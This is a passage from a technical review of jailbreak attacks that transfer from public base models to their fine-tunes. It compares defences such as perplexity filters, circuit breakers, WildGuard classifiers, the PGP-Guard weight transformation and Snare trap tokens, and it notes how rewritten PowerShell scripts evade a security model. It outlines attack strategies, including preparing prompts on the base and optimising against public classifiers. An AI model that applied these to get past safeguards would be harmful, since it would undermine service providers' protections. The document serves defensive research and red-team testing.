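*Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) compares the internals of Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a chat model for cybersecurity work, with those of the related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to see what specialized training had changed. The models had to decide whether scripts in PowerShell, a language for automating Windows computers, were malicious. Fetterman used 293 pairs of scripts, one malicious and one harmless, with the same kind of suspicious command in both.

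Fetterman looked for the components responsible for the decision by replacing the activity of selected attention heads (the parts of a layer that gather information from earlier tokens) and measuring how the decision changed. In Foundation-Sec, a route from one head in the first layer to three heads in layer 12 was especially important. Intervening on it cut the average margin in favour of "malicious" from 4.71 to 1.10 and reversed the decision for 87 of the 293 pairs. Llama also relied on the same first-layer head and on layer 12, but its decision depended on more heads, and a different one was dominant.

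The interventions are causal evidence that these heads influence each model's decisions. The claim that Foundation-Sec inherited the route is a reasonable inference from the resemblance. Fetterman calls Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the base, but Foundation-Sec's developers started from the raw Llama 3.1 8B, trained it further on cybersecurity text and then added their own instruction tuning. Each chat model was therefore tuned from the raw model, not from the other, and the shared route probably originated there. Running the same interventions on the raw model could confirm this.

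Foundation-Sec also had weaknesses that Llama lacked. Fetterman rewrote malicious scripts without changing what they did, such as by replacing a command's full name with its standard short form. Foundation-Sec wrongly passed 19 of the 153 rewritten scripts, while Llama caught all of them. In the missed scripts that Fetterman examined most closely, the inherited heads still responded to the malicious content, but other parts of the network reversed their effect on the decision.

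Some of this difference may come from Llama's stronger tendency to label scripts malicious. It wrongly flagged more of the harmless scripts, and its average margin in favour of "malicious" was about twice as large, so a small rewrite was less likely to change its answer. Classifying scripts is also a different task from refusing harmful requests, so the analogy with jailbreaks may not hold. But the case does show how screening prompts on a relative of the target can rule out ones that work, since an attacker who tried these rewrites on Llama first would have discarded all 19 successful ones.

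## Defences for a model whose base is public

A company that has fine-tuned a public model can't stop attackers from studying the original, so it can only change its own version or add protection around it. Tan and colleagues tested six existing defences against their own attack, probe-guided projection (PGP). PGP evolves readable jailbreak prompts on the base and uses linear probes, trained on the base's hidden states, to predict which prompts will still work after fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues also proposed a defence, PGP-Guard.

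### Six existing defences

The table shows PGP's transfer success rate on the AdvBench requests when the provider uses each defence.

| Defence | What the provider does | Llama-2-7b fine-tunes | Average, all eight bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 69.6% | 75.9% |
| Perplexity filter | Rejects prompts to which the fine-tune assigns a very low probability | 69.6% | 75.9% |
| In-context defence | Puts examples of refused harmful requests before each prompt | 67.4% | 70.1% |
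| Safety examples | Adds 1,000 harmful requests with refusals to the fine-tuning data | 66.6% | 64.9% |
| Self-reminder | Adds a system prompt that reminds the model to answer responsibly | 64.8% | 69.6% |
| Intent-aware training | Adds 1,000 fine-tuning examples labelled with the intent behind the request | 58.8% | 59.7% |
| Circuit breakers | Trains a small add-on to disrupt the hidden states that lead to harmful answers | 54.6% | 58.6% |

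The perplexity filter made no difference against PGP on any of the eight bases, because PGP's prompts read like ordinary text. In *Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 28% to 4% but left AutoDAN's at 61%.

The in-context defence and the self-reminder lowered PGP's success rate on every base, so they probably have an effect, but it averages only about six percentage points. The defences that change the model's training did better on average. PGP still succeeded on more than half of the requests against circuit breakers, the best of the six defences.

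These results may overstate how well the defences work, because PGP's prompts were not designed to get around them. An attacker who suspected that the model used a self-reminder could add a similar system prompt to the base while searching for a jailbreak. However, Tan and colleagues tested each defence alone, and a provider could combine several.

### Classifiers outside the model

Many deployed services use a separate classifier, although none of the six defences includes one. An input classifier reads the user's prompt and blocks it if it looks harmful, while an output classifier does the same with the model's answer. Neither depends on the fine-tuned model's refusals, so a prompt that exploits a weakness inherited from the base still has to get past any classifier the service uses.

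Du and colleagues tested several classifiers against five suffix attacks on three models. Two of the models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, are also public bases in the shared test bed. The table gives attack success rates for two of the classifiers, Llama Guard and WildGuard.

| Attack and model | No defence | Llama Guard, input | WildGuard, input | WildGuard, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
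| AutoDAN, Qwen2.5 | 61% | 38% | 1% | 1% |
| AutoDAN, Llama 3 | 29% | 23% | 4% | 4% |
| Guiding-GCG, Qwen2.5 | 89% | 41% | 0% | 2% |
| Guiding-GCG, Llama 3 | 38% | 20% | 0% | 2% |
| Average, five attacks on three models | 53% | 26% | 0% | 1% |

The WildGuard classifier stopped nearly all of the successful attacks, while Llama Guard stopped only about half. A third classifier, GuardReasoner, did about as well as WildGuard but added 10 to 12 seconds to each request, compared with a little over two seconds for WildGuard. WildGuard needed about 29 gigabytes of memory, which is a lot for a company running a seven-billion-parameter model.

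The AutoDAN results are the most relevant to PGP because both attacks evolve readable prompts. They suggest that a good classifier would block many PGP prompts too, but nobody has reported that test. The attacks in this comparison also optimized their prompts against the chat model, not the classifier. WildGuard is public, so an attacker could download it along with the base and look for prompts that get past both. A provider could make this harder by training a private classifier.

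### PGP-Guard: the same function in different weights

In PGP-Guard, the provider secretly alters the public model's weights in a way that should leave all its answers the same, then fine-tunes the altered copy as usual. The attacker can still download the original model but doesn't know how the provider changed it.

The first change reorders the hidden units in each layer's feed-forward block, which processes one token at a time. Suppose a block has two hidden units, which output 2 and 1 for some input, and the next set of weights multiplies these by 4 and 5. The result is 2 × 4 + 1 × 5 = 13. If the provider swaps the two units and also swaps the two multipliers, the result is 1 × 5 + 2 × 4, which is still 13. For a whole block, with P as the matrix that reorders the units:

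W₁′ = PW₁, b₁′ = Pb₁, W₂′ = W₂Pᵀ

The second change rescales the attention heads. A head computes how strongly one token attends to another by multiplying a query vector by a key vector, entry by entry, and adding the results. With a query of (1, 2) and a key of (3, 4), the score is 3 + 8 = 11. The provider might double the query's first entry and halve its second, then do the reverse to the key. The vectors become (2, 1) and (1.5, 8), and the score is still 11. PGP-Guard multiplies the queries by random factors and divides the keys by the same factors. It does the same with each head's value and output weights. The defence's secret key is the full list of reorderings and factors.

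The defence reduced PGP's transfer success rate from 69.6% to 18.2% on the Llama-2-7b fine-tunes and from 89.0% to 31.2% on the DeepSeek fine-tunes. Across all eight bases, the rate with the defence was between 16% and 34%.

PGP-Guard also had little effect on ordinary tasks. On the Llama-2-7b fine-tunes, accuracy on school mathematics problems was 29.3% with the defence and 28.3% without it. The share of answers containing valid Python code fell from 83.1% to 80.0% on CodeAlpaca, and a similar measure fell from 100% to 96.1% on CodeEvol.

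### Why the explanation doesn't work

Tan and colleagues argue that the altered model has a different internal representation from the public one, so fine-tuning no longer passes on the weaknesses that PGP exploits. But the altered model is supposed to answer any text, including an attacker's prompts, exactly as the public model does. Before fine-tuning, every jailbreak that works on the public base must therefore also work on the altered copy. For PGP on Llama-2-7b-chat, that means an 87% success rate.

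The changes would not affect the hidden states that PGP's probes take as input. The reordering happens inside a feed-forward block and the rescaling inside an attention head, so if both work as intended, each block passes exactly the same vector to the rest of the network as before.

*Disrupting Model Merging* (Wei, Yu and Sakuma, 2025) proposes reordering the units of a published fine-tune to stop people from combining it with another model by averaging their weights. Averaging works only if corresponding units are in the same places, so reordering them ruins the result. The method makes less sense as a defence against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak prompt doesn't require the units of two models to line up.

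Any protection must therefore arise during fine-tuning, and reordering can't provide it. If G₁ is the gradient for the original weights W₁ and η is the learning rate, one step of training on the reordered weights gives:

PW₁ − ηPG₁ = P(W₁ − ηG₁)

This is the ordinary updated model with its units in a different order. In the two-unit example, each unit receives the same update whichever place it occupies. The same holds for Adam, a popular training method that adjusts the step for each weight separately. With the same data and random seed, fine-tuning the reordered model should produce a reordered copy of the ordinary fine-tune that gives the same answers apart from rounding errors.

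Rescaling does affect training. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows that multiplying a head's query weights by c and dividing its key weights by c leaves the answers unchanged but divides the query gradients by c and multiplies the key gradients by c. If the provider doubles the query weights and halves the key weights, a plain gradient step moves each stored query weight half as far. Because the stored weight is twice the original, this is equivalent to moving the original weight a quarter as far. For the key weights, the step is equivalent to moving the originals four times as far. With Adam, which largely ignores gradient size, the equivalent steps are about half as large for query weights and twice as large for key weights.

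PGP-Guard therefore makes the effective learning rate vary across attention weights, which could lead to a different fine-tune. But this is unlikely to explain such a large drop, because PGP's success rate hardly changed when Tan and colleagues varied the learning rate for one fine-tune. Uneven rates might have a larger effect, especially if some of the random factors are extreme, but the paper doesn't give their range.

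### A possible problem with rotary position encodings

Another possibility is that the altered model is not equivalent to the original. Llama, DeepSeek and the other bases in the test bed use rotary position encodings to represent word order. Before a head compares a query with a key, the model groups the entries of each vector into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. The rotation mixes the two entries in a pair, so if they were scaled by different factors, those factors no longer cancel out.

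The problem appears with the same two vectors when the tokens' positions differ by an amount that rotates the key a quarter turn relative to the query. The original key (3, 4) becomes (−4, 3), and its score with the query (1, 2) is −4 + 6 = 2. The rescaled key (1.5, 8) becomes (−8, 1.5), and its score with the rescaled query (2, 1) is −16 + 1.5 = −14.5, so the head would attend to different tokens.

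Several papers have worked out which changes are safe. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) proves that a change to the queries and keys preserves every attention score only if it commutes with the rotations, meaning that the order of the two operations makes no difference. *FPTQuant* (2025), which uses such changes to compress models, gives each pair of entries one scaling factor and one rotation. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) finds that models with rotary encodings allow far fewer changes than models without them. Kim notes that the simplest safe option is to use one factor for a whole head. Rescaling the values and output weights is also safe, because the rotations don't affect them.

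PGP-Guard's equations allow a different factor for every entry and omit position encodings. The method it borrows from Wei and colleagues draws all these factors at random. If the researchers implemented the equations as written, they disturbed the model's attention before fine-tuning began. But Wei and colleagues tested Llama 2 and report that protected models kept their performance. Their code may handle position encodings correctly, or the factors may be close enough to 1 to do little damage.

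Disturbance to the model would explain the results better than the official account does. Fine-tuning could restore the abilities that ordinary tasks need, while prompts closely optimized for the undisturbed base might stop working. The small declines in valid code are consistent with this, although they could also be due to chance. If this is what happened, PGP-Guard may still protect the model, but adding random noise to the weights might work just as well.

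### What guessing the key shows

Tan and colleagues also simulated an attacker who tries to guess the secret key. In each trial, the attacker applied a random key to the public base, fine-tuned the result and used it to prepare new prompts. The researchers ran ten trials for each of three bases and reported the highest success rate on each fine-tune. These rates ranged from 21.6% to 38.1% and averaged 29.9%. Each trial took about 12 GPU-hours.

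The key-guessing results are weak evidence that the secret matters. If PGP-Guard preserves the model's function, a copy with the wrong key gives the same answers as one with the right key, so an attacker gains nothing by guessing the key. The best guesses on the Llama-2-7b fine-tunes averaged 23.3% success, compared with 18.2% for the ordinary attack. But if each trial used 100 requests and the trials varied independently, chance alone would raise the best of ten from 18% to about 24%.

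An attacker who obtained the protected weights could mount a stronger attack because, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge, an approximate key can be recovered from them. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (2026) examines the weaknesses of similar transformations when the protected model is public. This weakness matters less for a service that keeps its weights private.

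### The ablation that would settle it

The most informative experiment would be to attack the altered model before any fine-tuning. If PGP already does much worse on the altered copy than on the public base, the transformation has changed the model's function. If it does equally well on both, the protection must come from the fine-tuning. Kim similarly recommends comparing the outputs of the original and altered models before drawing conclusions from their gradients.

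In the second case, the researchers could fine-tune separate copies with only one change each, using the same data and random seed:

- **Reordering only.** PGP's success rate should stay at about 69.6% on the Llama-2-7b fine-tunes. A large drop would point to some other difference between the experiments.
- **Values and output weights rescaled.** This preserves the function even with rotary encodings, so a drop would implicate the changed step sizes.
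- **Queries and keys rescaled, with one factor per head.** This also preserves the function. Comparing it with the version that uses a separate factor for every entry would show how much of the effect comes from breaking the rotations.

Running GCG directly on the protected fine-tunes would also help show whether PGP-Guard makes them harder to jailbreak in general. If GCG succeeded as often as before, PGP-Guard would only have made them less like their base. That would still be useful against an attacker who has only the base, but not against one who can attack the service through queries.

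### Snare: setting traps for suffix searches

Du and colleagues took a different approach with Snare, which tries to mislead the attacker's search. The provider chooses 100 rare tokens as traps, then trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay frozen. The training compares a random suffix S with a copy S′ in which a trap token replaces one of the others. If L is the loss that GCG tries to minimize, one part of the training objective is:

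max(0, L(S′) − L(S) + γ)

The first term reaches zero only when the loss for the suffix with the trap is lower than the loss for the suffix without it by at least the margin γ, so a search is likely to choose the suffix with the trap. A second term makes the gradients favour trap tokens. A third keeps the loss on S′ from falling so low that the model would comply. The last encourages a harmless answer without a typical refusal phrase, so attacks that look only for refusals stop too early. A search should therefore either fail or produce a suffix containing trap tokens, which the provider can detect.

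Across five suffix attacks on three models, Snare reduced the average success rate from 53% to 1%. But the 1% excludes jailbreaks with a detectable trap. Including them, 124 of 1,500 attempts (8.3%) succeeded. Guiding-GCG succeeded in 91 of its 300 attempts, and all 91 prompts contained a trap token. A provider that checks for trap tokens before answering can block these prompts, but if it only checks its records afterwards, the attacker has already received the answer.

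The check rarely flags harmless text on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 (0.23% of inputs), but it does so for about 5% of inputs on Vicuna, where it has to match strings of characters instead of tokens. Snare also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.7 points for Llama 3, 1.5 for Qwen2.5 and 4.2 for Vicuna.

On Qwen2.5, no GCG attack succeeded against Snare, even when the attacker knew and avoided all the trap tokens and ran the search for 4,000 steps, compared with 28% on the undefended model. This test covered only one attack and one model. Snare was less effective against some attacks that don't search for suffixes, such as PAIR, whose success rate on Qwen2.5 fell only from 14% to 10%.

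Ordinary refusal training was less effective. Du and colleagues trained another adapter only to refuse the same harmful requests. AutoDAN's success rate fell from 29% to 14% on Llama 3 but hardly changed on Qwen2.5 (61% before and 62% after). Adding safety examples also had a modest effect in the tests against PGP.

### Do adapters stop attacks made on the base?

One of Snare's results seems to contradict the main findings on transfer from a base to its fine-tunes. Du and colleagues ran Guiding-GCG on each undefended base and tried the suffixes on the version with an adapter. The success rate fell to zero on all three models. In their appendix, they attribute this to "LoRA adaptation", the standard name for this kind of training, so the wording suggests that any adapter would have the same effect.

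The adapters in this experiment are the Snare defence itself. Tan and colleagues instead tested PGP on models with adapters trained for general instruction-following, and it succeeded 66% to 85% of the time. The adapters in the two studies have the same rank (a setting that controls their size) and modify the same parts of the attention heads, but the training and the attack differ in important ways.

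| | Ordinary adapters | Snare adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 8 | 8 |
| Weights modified | Queries and values | Queries and values |
| Training | Alpaca instructions | Trap objectives on harmful requests, plus harmless instructions |
| Attack prepared on the base | PGP | Guiding-GCG |
| Success on the adapted model | 66% to 85% | 0% |

PGP's greater strength as an attack probably explains only part of the gap. In the shared test bed, Guiding-GCG prompts prepared on the right base still worked about a third of the time on fine-tunes of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Those models were fully fine-tuned, which changes far more weights than an adapter does, so a small adapter is unlikely to remove the weakness unless it is trained to do so.

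The zeros also don't appear to come from Snare's unusual way of counting successes. Suffixes made on an undefended base rarely contain trap tokens (none did in a GCG test on Qwen2.5), so the trap check would have removed few successful prompts.

Two experiments would complete the comparison. Running Guiding-GCG against an ordinary adapter would show how much of the attack's failure comes from Snare's training. Running PGP against Snare would show whether the defence works against prompts chosen to survive fine-tuning. Providers also need to know whether the traps still work if they later train the model on their own tasks.

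### What a provider can do now

A provider can test its fine-tune with prompts made on its own base before releasing it. This is fairly cheap. On Llama-2-7b-chat, Tan and colleagues needed about three minutes to generate each PGP prompt and ten for each GCG prompt, so 100 requests would take roughly 5 hours with PGP or 17 with GCG. A useful test would include the following steps:

1. Run several attacks on the base, including at least one that writes readable prompts.
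2. Send all the resulting prompts to the complete service, with its system prompt and classifiers switched on. Include prompts that failed on the base, because fine-tuning may have introduced new weaknesses.
3. Repeat the test with prompts from an unrelated base. If they work equally well, the problem is probably a general weakness, not one inherited from the base.
4. Read a sample of the answers, since automatic judges make mistakes.
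5. Repeat the test whenever the model or its defences change.

A provider that tests its fine-tune only by attacking it directly can underestimate the risk from prompts made on the base. On the Llama-2-7b fine-tunes, PGP prompts made on the base succeeded 69.6% of the time, against 47.4% for GCG with full access to the fine-tune. Even if none of 100 prompts succeeds, that does not prove the model is safe, because the true success rate could still be as high as about 3% and a different attack might do better.

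If the test finds a serious weakness, existing evidence suggests that adding a strong classifier is better than relying on a system prompt or a few refusal examples. Limiting suspicious queries also helps, but it won't stop an attacker who prepares the whole attack on the base model. PGP's success rate against the Llama-2-7b fine-tunes rose from 69.6% to 79.4% with query access, so blocking those queries would have lowered it by only about ten points.

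Hiding the name of the base might deter a casual attacker, and it has little downside for the provider unless the licence requires disclosure or customers expect it. But an attacker may still identify the base from the service's answers, and hiding it does nothing against query-only attacks such as PAIR. PGP can also succeed without the right base. Even with Llama-2-13b-chat, a comparatively poor source, its average success rate on other models' fine-tunes was about 37%. A provider that keeps its base secret should therefore still test the service as if attackers know the base.
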